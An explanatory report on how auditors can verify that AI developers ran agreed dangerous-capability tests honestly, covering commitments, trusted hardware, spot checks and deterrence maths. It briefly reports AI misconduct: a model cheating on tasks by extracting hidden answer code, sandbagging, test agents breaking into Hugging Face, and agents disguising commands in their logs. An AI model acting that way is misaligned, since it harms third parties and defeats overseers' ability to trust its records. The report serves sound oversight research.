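# Verifying that an AI developer ran an agreed audit correctly

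## The parties, the audit protocol and the tools for checking it

In an AI audit, an outside party checks a company's claims about its AI models, or the company's conduct against a standard. Many audits include a test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The company usually keeps the model on its own machines, so the outside party often can run only part of the test or none of it. Verifying such an audit means confirming that the company ran the test as agreed and reported the actual result.

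The *developer* is the company whose model is being audited, and it runs all or part of the test. The *auditor* is the outside party that needs convincing. Cryptographers, who supply many of the methods, call the developer the prover and the auditor the verifier.

### An example audit

Suppose an auditor has written 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, and a developer has an unreleased model. They agree that the developer will use its own computers to test the model on every question and will report the number of correct answers. They also agree that a score below 600 will count as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level hazardous knowledge. The developer runs the test and reports a score of 540.

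The auditor now has one number, reported by the developer. If the true score was 640, the developer had a reason to report a lower one, and the auditor cannot tell from the number alone whether it did. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, note that outsiders must take such results for closed models "at face value", because a dishonest provider can invent the individual answers or just the average. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of checking methods, rates self-reported evaluations as easy to arrange but providing "very little confidence" on their own.

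### What the audit protocol fixes

The *audit protocol* is the agreed specification of the test. A *deviation* is any departure from it by the developer, deliberate or not. In the example, the protocol has seven parts.

| Part | What the parties fix | What the auditor has if the developer runs the test alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One exact set of weights, the numbers that training produced | The developer's name for the model |
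| System prompt and safeguards | The standing instructions that precede every question, and whether filters on hazardous content are on or off | The developer's description |
| Test data | The 1,000 questions and the answer key | Its own copy, but no view of which questions the model received |
| Code | The program that feeds questions to the model, with any tools the model may use | Perhaps a copy of the program, but no evidence that this program ran |
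| Sampling settings | Temperature (how much chance enters the model's choice of words), answer length, number of attempts | The developer's word |
| Scoring | One point for each match with the key, and a rule for refusals and unreadable answers | The total |
| Report | How many runs there will be, and which results the developer must disclose | Whatever the developer sends |

Seemingly minor choices about how a test is run can change a score substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

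The scoring rule can matter even more. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working hours, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if the cheating attempts were excluded. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If an audit with a pass mark left the scoring rule open, each side could argue for the figure it preferred.

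A developer can also run every test correctly but publish the results selectively. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers' finding that one frontier company tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the best-scoring one. The protocol should therefore cover how the developer reports the results as well as how it runs the audit.

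Existing reporting standards cover many of the same details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 items a developer should disclose about a chemical or biological test, including the number of questions, the grading method, the exact model version, the active safeguards and the sampling settings. In its sample text, a developer registers in advance that a score under 60% would rule out expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting, a pass mark much like the one in the example. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, recommends giving evaluators the system prompts and the developer's earlier internal results. Disclosing these details makes a protocol precise, but a developer could fill in every item of such a standard and still misdescribe the test it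 ran.

The protocol is also separate from the access agreement, the contract under which an auditor works. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists what that contract should settle: access rights, the handling of sensitive information, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. Such a contract gives the auditor a right to information and perhaps a remedy if the developer withholds it, but the auditor still needs some way to find out whether the developer has withheld anything.

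### Where the developer's word still carries the audit

Outside testers often get more than a single number. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access through an API, which lets outsiders send questions to a model on the company's servers. METR could run its own tasks and read the answers, which removes several of the gaps in the table. But testers cannot tell from an API which weights produced an answer. METR also used OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire. A year earlier, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" had raised METR's confidence that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading.

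Under this arrangement, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, but reports no interference with its conclusions.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that as of December 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. They propose four levels of assurance for audits and consider the upper two not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At the lower two, an auditor may catch a company's mistakes but is less likely to catch deliberate deception. The upper two aim to catch both. How strong a check an auditor needs therefore depends on what the developer might do, from making a careless mistake to planning fraud.

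### Three questions about a reported score

An auditor who receives the figure of 540 has three things to ask about it.

*Did the developer run the agreed procedure?* This question covers every row of the table: whether the developer used the right weights and the agreed settings, ran all 1,000 questions, and did the arithmetic honestly.

A developer can correctly follow a protocol that is a poor test of the model. The questions might be too easy, or the model might have seen them in training. The model might also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

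The model tested in an audit may not be the one in use. Companies often test before release. OpenAI, for example, has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints (saved states of a model still in development) since GPT-4. McCaslin and colleagues warn that an earlier version may be substantially less capable than the final one. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best, so a developer would have a motive to present one and deploy the other. Brundage and colleagues add that even when the weights are identical, a new system prompt, filter or tool can change how the product behaves.

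Cryptographic proofs, attested hardware, recomputation and hidden test questions mainly help check whether the developer ran the agreed procedure, which is the main subject here. Some of them also help check whether the tested model matches the deployed one, but none of them improves a weak set of questions.

### Each side has something to hide

Developers rarely let the auditor solve this problem by taking a copy of the model and running the 1,000 questions itself. The weights cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, and a competitor or a criminal could use a stolen copy. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

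The auditor could instead send its questions to the developer, but it has its own reasons not to. Questions that reach a developer's servers may end up in training data, by accident or on purpose, and later models would then score well from memory. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. The questions in the example are also hazardous, since a good question about making a pathogen more dangerous reveals something about how to do it.

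Bucknall and colleagues call this the *mutual privacy problem*. It arises when each party needs information for the evaluation that the other wants to keep private. They argue that existing arrangements have mostly protected the developer and neglected the auditor. *TRUCE* (2024), an earlier proposal for private benchmarks, sorts the arrangements by whom the parties must trust: the model's owner if the questions go to an API, the owner of the questions if the weights are open, or a third party that sees both.

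### The basic tools

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. A standard hash function turns the model's weights, which may fill hundreds of gigabytes, into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different string. If the developer publishes the hash before the test, the auditor can later compare it with the hash of whatever file the developer claims to have used. This check relies on the mathematical assumption that nobody can find two files with the same hash. No one has proved this assumption, but more than twenty years of attempts have failed to break it for the functions in common use.

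A plain hash does not always hide the data. If the auditor published the hash of one entry in the answer key, the developer could hash A, B, C and D and see which one matched. A *commitment* prevents this by mixing a random string into the data before hashing it. As with a sealed envelope, the sender can no longer change the contents, and nobody else can read them until the sender opens it. Like a plain hash, a commitment requires trust in mathematics. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an audit in which the developer commits to its model before the auditor draws the test questions, so that it cannot pick a different model after seeing them.

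A *Merkle tree* is a way to commit to many items at once and reveal them one at a time. The auditor hashes each of the 1,000 questions, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. It publishes only the root. To show later that question 417 was in the original set, the auditor reveals that question and about ten hashes along its path to the root, and the other 999 questions stay hidden. The method needs no trust beyond trust in the hash function. (If the questions are guessable, the auditor adds a random string to each, as with any commitment.)

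A *digital signature* shows who issued a statement. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the developer signs its report of 540, it cannot later claim to have reported something else, and nobody can alter the report on its way to the auditor without the auditor being able to detect it. Both sides have to trust the mathematics and trust the signer to keep the private key secret. A signature is not evidence that the statement is true, since a developer can also sign a false score.

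*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a *zero-knowledge proof* as a proof of correct computation that others can check without repeating the computation or seeing the model or its inputs. In the example, the developer would send the score together with a proof that the committed weights, run through the agreed program on the agreed questions, give 540 right answers. The proof may be an exchange, as in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), where the developer sends a first message, the auditor replies with a random challenge, and the developer has to answer it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives a finance example in which an auditor confirms that a bank's committed model produced a credit-risk score but never sees the model's parameters. Here too the auditor relies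 on mathematics, although some proof systems, including the one in the bank example, also depend on an honest one-time setup. Usually the developer computes the proof and therefore needs the questions, so the model stays hidden from the auditor but the questions don't stay hidden from the developer. The amount of computation required is also a serious obstacle for large models.

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), also called an enclave, can keep both the developer's weights and the auditor's questions secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". The owner of the machine cannot look inside. Before anyone sends data, the chip issues an *attestation*, a signed statement of which software the TEE has loaded, and each party checks it. The developer then sends in its encrypted weights, and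 the auditor sends in its encrypted questions. The TEE returns the score with a signed statement that ties it to hashes of the model, the questions and the code. Trask and colleagues ran a pilot of this kind with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The parties have to trust the chip maker, whose keys the attestation relies on, and the software inside the TEE not to leak the secrets.

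*Recomputation* means running part of the work again, say 50 of the 1,000 questions, and comparing the answers with the developer's records. It needs no special mathematics or hardware. Brundage and colleagues include it in their second assurance level, where auditors reproduce a sample of a company's internal evaluations to see whether the company conducted them as described. The check relies on trusting the second run, which has to be outside the developer's control. Two honest runs also have to agree closely enough that a mismatch is evidence of a problem. Whoever does the rerun needs the weights and the questions, so the conflict over secrets returns unless both sides accept the same third party or the rerun takes place inside a TEE.

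## Which deviations by the developer a check must withstand

In the running example, the developer reports 540 correct answers and the auditor suspects the true figure was 640. The developer could create that gap at any stage of the test, and most of the deviations that would create it could also be honest mistakes.

| Stage | Deviation | Honest mistake with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the model | The developer tests an older or deliberately weakened model | An engineer loads the wrong checkpoint, or a lower-precision copy made to save memory |
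| Sending the questions | It adds an instruction to answer badly, or rewords the questions | A formatting fault cuts off the last answer option, or a hazard filter stays on |
| Running the model | It skips questions and records wrong answers for them | Some requests time out, and the program counts them as wrong |
| Recording the answers | It changes right answers to wrong ones | The program that picks out the chosen letter misreads some replies |
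| Scoring | It alters the answer key or marks right answers as wrong | The key is one line out of step with the questions, or staff misread the rule on refusals |
| Reporting | It runs the test many times and reports the lowest score | A team reruns the test after a crash and forgets to mention the first run |

The auditor can rarely infer the developer's intent from a mismatch alone, but there are exceptions. For example, 100 changes that all fall on right answers would be hard to explain as an accident, because a program that misreads replies would misread wrong answers too.

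The score of 540 is wrong either way, but a mistake calls for a corrected rerun, while fraud calls for a penalty. The parties can avoid some arguments about intent by agreeing beforehand that the developer must log every crash, rerun and discarded result. An unexplained gap in the log then breaches the protocol, whatever caused it.

Selective reporting is awkward to catch because every record the developer hands over can be genuine. Suppose the model has a 64% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others. Its scores will average 640 with a standard deviation of about 15, and roughly one run in 260 will fall below the pass mark of 600. A developer that ran the test several hundred times would probably get such a run and could give the auditor a complete and accurate log of it. If the average were 610, about one run in four would do. (Real models answer many questions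 the same way every time, which narrows the spread and makes this trick harder.)

Swapping inputs is also hard to detect from the outside. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's real response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers as the audited models, then trained detectors to separate honest responses from swapped ones. Detection depended on access to the model's internals, and the early layers helped most. The classifiers were tiny compared with a language model, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that an auditor who sees only answers would struggle to notice this deviation.

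### Passive, covert and malicious developers

How much evidence the auditor needs depends on how far the developer might go. Cryptographers distinguish three kinds of party.

A *passive* developer follows the protocol but may try to learn secrets from what it sees. It reports the true score, but it may keep the 1,000 questions in its logs and train its next model on them. The auditor doesn't need proof that such a developer's score is right, but the protocol has to hide the questions from the developer, for instance by keeping them inside a TEE. Real companies also make mistakes, which the cryptographic definition leaves out. Comparing hashes, keeping a complete log and rechecking the scoring would catch most of the mistakes in the table, because nobody is trying to hide them.

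A *covert* developer deviates only if the auditor is unlikely enough to catch it. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced this model in 2007 with business and politics in mind, where a cheat who is exposed loses money or reputation. Spot checks are enough against a covert developer if three conditions hold. The developer must hand over its records, or commit to their contents, before the auditor chooses what to check, and it must not be able to predict that choice. The auditor also needs evidence that would convince a third party, such as a signed record that contradicts a rerun. Without such evidence, the developer can deny that it deviated and avoid any penalty.

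A *malicious* developer may deviate in any way, at any step, and the threat of a penalty does not stop it. A developer with honest management also counts as malicious if an intruder controls its machines or an employee cheats for private motives. Passing a spot check that catches 95% of cheats is weak evidence that a malicious developer ran the audit correctly, because it will cheat even with a 5% chance of success. The auditor needs a check that a false score almost never passes, whatever the developer tries. Cryptographers measure this by the *soundness error*, the greatest probability that a false statement passes the check, and they commonly aim for less than one in a trillion.

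### When cheating does not pay

For a covert developer, the auditor can calculate how good a spot check has to be. Let *G* be what the developer gains from a false score if nobody notices, *L* what it loses if the auditor catches it, and *p* the probability that the auditor does. Honest reporting brings neither the gain nor the loss. The expected value of cheating is

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*.

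Cheating does not pay if this is negative, that is, if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*. Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives *p* × (*G* + *L*) > *G*, and so

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose that passing the test lets the developer launch on schedule, which is worth $10 million, and that being caught cheating would cost it $100 million in fines, lost contracts and damaged reputation. To deter cheating, the probability of catching it, *p*, must then exceed 10/110, or about 9.1%, so a check that catches one cheat in ten would be just enough.

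The auditor has to work out *p* for the smallest deviation that brings the gain. In the example, changing 41 right answers is enough to lower the score from 640 to 599, which is below the pass mark, and 41 changes are harder to detect than the 100 needed to report 540.

The formula also assumes that a developer loses its gain when the auditor catches it. If the developer has already used the false score to launch the product and collect the $10 million, the condition becomes *p* > *G*/*L*, or 10%. That is a small change here, but if the penalty were no larger than the gain, no detection probability would be high enough to deter cheating.

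Uncertain penalties weaken deterrence more. If only one in five exposed cheats pays the $100 million, because the others settle or win in court, the expected penalty is $20 million and *p* must exceed 33%, even if all of them forfeit the gain. Deterrence also depends on the developer's own estimates of *p* and *L*. A developer that overrates its ability to hide cheating will cheat under a check that should deter it.

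The argument fails in practice when the gain is very large. If *G* is $1 billion and *L* stays at $100 million, *p* must exceed 90.9%. Raising the penalty helps only up to a point, since a company cannot lose more than it has, and one close to bankruptcy has little to lose. The person who decides to cheat may also get a bonus or a promotion while the company's shareholders bear the loss.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. If an honest developer has a probability *f* of being punished for a mistake, it loses *f* × *L* on average, and the condition becomes *p* > (*G* + *f* × *L*) / (*G* + *L*). With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the required detection probability in the example rises from 9.1% to 10.9%. The increase is modest, but a developer that expects punishment for honest mistakes has a good reason to refuse the audit.

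### Making a protocol safe against a malicious developer

Where deterrence fails, the auditor needs a protocol that works however the developer behaves. In the 1980s the cryptographers Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a general way to build one. Their method starts with a protocol that is safe if everyone follows it and adds three requirements.

1. *Each party commits to its inputs.* The developer commits to the weights, and the auditor to the questions and the answer key. Otherwise the developer could switch models halfway through, and the auditor could change the key after seeing the answers. A claim that an answer "came from the model" would also mean very little, because some set of weights can be found to produce almost any answer.

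2. *The parties draw the random choices jointly,* so that neither can steer them. Where chance enters a model's choice of words, a random number called a seed determines the outcome. A developer that picks its own seed can try hundreds in private and use the one that gives a score below 600. In cryptographic protocols, badly chosen random numbers can also expose the other party's secrets, and the original safety argument holds only if each party draws its numbers fairly.

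3. *Each party proves that every message it sends is correct.* The proof must show that the message is the one the protocol prescribes, given the committed inputs, the jointly drawn random numbers and the messages received so far. Commitments and fair seeds settle what the developer should compute, but without a proof it could still compute the right answer and send a different one. The proof has to be zero-knowledge, since a developer that proved its honesty by revealing the weights would lose what the protocol was meant to protect.

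Together, these requirements mean that a malicious developer can only send the correct message, send a false one that fails the check, or refuse to finish. To keep going, it has to act like a passive developer, and the original protocol was already safe against passive developers.

The guarantee covers only what happens after the developer commits to a model. If the developer commits to a weakened model, the recipe takes those weights as its input and proves that they scored 540. The auditor needs other evidence that the committed model is the one the company actually uses.

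The third requirement, the proofs, takes by far the most computation for a large model. Against a covert developer, an auditor can keep the commitments and the joint random choices but replace the proofs with spot checks. The developer still has to fix its model and records before it knows which answers the auditor will examine, and the auditor can use the deterrence condition to calculate how many to examine. Spot checks take much less computation than proofs but don't provide near-certainty.

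### Assurance levels for whole audits

The deviations above concern a single test, but an auditor may also need to know whether the company has other models or hidden training runs. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of whole companies. They call their cost figures loose and very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Access | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor may miss |
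|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | API access to several versions of a model, plus some internal information | Glaring gaps between policies and documents; dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, interviews with staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked results | Long-running concealment, undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud |
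| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment or involves several colluding parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, inspections of hardware and sites, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

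The levels correspond roughly to the kinds of developer. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor gathers direct evidence but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. Both levels suit a developer that might be careless. AAL-3 would make cheating risky enough to deter many covert developers, though Brundage and colleagues expect that a very sceptical party would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high. Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a well-funded company that exploits every opportunity to cheat.

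AAL-4 is described as "treaty-grade" because it is modeled on arms control, where states check on rivals they do not trust. One possible use is an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety. Auditors at this level would make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer bounties to employees who report undisclosed computing. Separate teams would repeat each other's work, and other teams would attack the verification tools.

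Much of the technology for such checks does not exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a well-resourced state is trying to defeat the checks, and warns that TEEs on existing AI chips may not be secure enough against such an opponent. It adds that inspectors with physical access to a data centre can often replace a missing technical check. But a developer that will not let an auditor copy its weights would probably be reluctant to grant that access.

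In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

A strong check on one test does not make the whole audit as strong. A developer could give the auditor a cryptographic proof of its score of 540 that even a malicious developer could not fake, and the auditor might still know nothing about the company's other models.

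### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation over six days at OpenAI's offices. The parties had agreed on seven questions in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

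METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms these points and adds details that count both for and against the arrangement. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited METR's team back twice after the team raised questions about the data. OpenAI also added one of the seven questions, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, its own researchers had no access to the main model either. The only exception to OpenAI's right to redact was that METR could always describe the general scope and terms of its work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the redactions its report points out.

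The investigation had to deal with selective reporting. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agent runs, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted that this set was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI used a simpler, broader search and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. METR then drew a random sample of 100 messages that the agents had posted to each other and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

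This did test completeness, but both sets of records came from OpenAI. METR could request data but could not fetch it directly from OpenAI's systems. It relied on OpenAI's statement that nobody had redacted the transcripts, and saw no sign that anyone had. The agents had also falsified parts of the record. METR estimates that in over 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised commands as something else, in what appeared to be small-scale experiments. Logs can therefore contain false information even when the developer hands them over honestly.

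METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free API credits. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

The investigation is close to AAL-1 on the scale of assurance levels, though it was shorter than a typical AAL-1 audit and covered one incident. It went further than AAL-1 in two respects. OpenAI handed over more than a thousand transcripts from its own test runs, and the team questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Brundage and colleagues expect samples of internal logs and wider staff interviews only from AAL-2 upwards. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs more, and wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and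 search the training data for similar cases.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Later that month, the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

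An evaluator who works inside the company can watch a test as it happens, see which weights the program loads and ask an engineer about a missing run. This makes most of the deviations in the table riskier for the developer, though how much riskier depends on the terms of the arrangement.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive such access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's policy is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. NPR points out that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies, a possible conflict of interest that neither firm's press release addressed.

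OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR and the research organisations Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will carry out two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish its findings.

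Critics say these terms fall short of the September promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of an assessor's team. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet,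 and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Letting assessors talk only to approved staff lowers *p*, the chance of exposure, and so weakens deterrence. A company can prepare documents for an assessor, but it has less control over what an engineer might mention at lunch, and a covert developer has to take that risk into account.

The rules on publication are more balanced. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Readers would then at least know that a gap exists, which they could not learn from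 a score alone.

Apollo's pilot is close to AAL-2 in length and access. AAL-3 would require an audit lasting several years, in which the auditor has the authority to examine any system and interview anyone relevant, and is paid by a source other than the audited company. Anthropic's offer to give METR employee-like access would partly meet AAL-3's access requirement, if it works as announced.

Many outside tests still take place under much weaker conditions. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days to evaluate the model Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and he wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

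### The California auditor laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in 2026 that begin to regulate AI auditors in California, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require the companies with the most powerful systems to have embedded evaluators, and whether it should define an adequate audit.

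Standards and a registry can help the public judge which evaluators are competent and independent, but they do not by themselves show that a developer ran the agreed test, or settle who pays the evaluators. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who backed both laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in. Such an auditor may find a deviation and hesitate to report it, which has the same effect on *p* as failing to find it. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

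Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in the same report that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to satisfy the law. A legal duty to be audited could have this effect, but a precise audit protocol would limit how little a developer could do.

Penalties remain hard to predict. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The law covers only "critical safety incidents", defined narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The agents were taking part in an evaluation. Yet California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general cited the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A developer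 deciding whether to falsify a test score would struggle to estimate *L* from these two outcomes.

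## Fixing the model, the tests and the random choices in advance

A developer that picks its model after seeing the questions, or its random seed after seeing the scores, can produce a misleading result without altering any answers. To prevent this, before the run starts, the parties fix everything that affects the score. This takes little computing, since one machine can hash a few hundred gigabytes of weights in well under an hour and the other files are small.

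1. *The developer commits to the weights.* The commitment has to cover the exact file that will run, since a lower-precision copy of the same model has a different hash. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a scheme for auditing language-model services, the provider publishes a hash of its full-precision reference model when it deploys the service.
2. *The developer commits to the inference code and settings.* These include the program that runs the model, the system prompt, the filters, the temperature and the maximum answer length.
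3. *The auditor commits to the questions and the answer key.* This protects the developer against a later change to either.
4. *Both sign the scoring code and the rules.* The rules cover the pass mark of 600, refusals, crashes and the number of runs. None of this is secret between the parties, so a plain hash will do.
5. *They timestamp the commitments* with an independent service or in a public log.
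6. *They draw the random numbers together.* Only then does the developer see any questions.

The parties also have to agree on the exact format of each file, because an extra space in a settings file changes its hash. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) gives similar advice to people who want to prove that a hidden mark in a model is theirs. They should encode the evidence in one standard form, add a random string, get an independent timestamp and fix the test rules in advance. They must not leave out failed tests afterwards.

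### Binding, hiding and salts

A commitment is *binding* if nobody can feasibly find two different files that match it, and *hiding* if the other party learns nothing about the file from it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* writes the procedure as

com = Commit(*m*; *ρ*),

where *m* is the data and *ρ* is a fresh random string, often called a *salt*. To open the commitment, the sender reveals both, and the other side hashes them together and compares the result.

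The salt hides values that would otherwise be easy to guess. Nobody could guess an unreleased model's weights, but a temperature is usually a number such as 0.7 or 1, and an entry in the answer key may be just A, B, C or D. With a random 256-bit salt, a guesser would have to try each possible value with 2²⁵⁶ different salts, which is far beyond any computer.

Every item needs its own salt. If the auditor used one salt for the whole answer key, opening the first answer would reveal that salt, and the developer could work out each of the other answers in at most four tries. Salting the weights is also useful, because an outsider who saw the same unsalted hash in two audits would know that the developer had not changed its model.

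### Opening one question out of 5,000

Suppose the auditor in the example writes a pool of 5,000 questions and uses 1,000 of them in each audit. A Merkle tree lets the auditor commit to the whole pool while showing the developer only the questions in use, so the other 4,000 remain unseen for later audits.

The auditor hashes each question together with its number and a salt, builds the tree and publishes the root. To reveal question 417, it sends the question, its salt and thirteen other hashes. The developer hashes the question with its number and salt, joins the result to the hash for question 418, and hashes the pair. It joins that to the hash covering questions 419 and 420, then to the one covering 421 to 424, and so on, hashing each time. After thirteen rounds, the result should match the published root. Thirteen rounds are enough because 2¹³ is 8,192, the first power of two above 5,000.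 If the auditor had changed one word of the question, the result would not match. The thirteen hashes take up only 416 bytes.

The auditor puts the answer key in a separate tree with separate salts. It can then open the questions at the start and keep the answers sealed until the developer has committed to the model's replies. Otherwise, a developer that wanted to lower the score could use the answer key to find correct replies and make them wrong.

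The developer can commit to its own records in the same way and open only the ones the auditor asks for. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the developer commits to the intermediate values of a model's calculation, and the auditor checks only those along a random path through the network.

### Public timestamps

If the parties only email each other the hashes, each has a dated copy, but a regulator has to trust their account of the timing, even if both wanted the audit to go well. An independent timestamping service removes that need by signing the hash together with the time. The hashes can also be posted to a public log, a list whose operator can add entries but can't remove any without outsiders noticing. The log contains only hashes, so it doesn't reveal the weights or the questions.

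Manifund's *PRML* page (2026), a funding appeal by the software's developer, describes a small working system of this kind. Before an evaluation, the user writes nine fields into a file and hashes it. A timestamping service signs the hash, and the user can also enter it in Rekor, a public log. Anyone can later check the receipt offline. The developer claims only that the receipt shows the pass mark was set before the evaluation. The software does not yet have a standard way to tie the hashed file to evidence from the run itself, which the developer calls the main technical gap.

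The same author read 29 published case studies from a Singapore programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the decision rule in only three. The author has a product to promote, but the count suggests that readers often cannot tell what would have counted as a failure, or when that was decided. One assurance firm objected that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. That may well be enough for the firm and its client, but the public log is more useful for convincing people who were not party to the plan.

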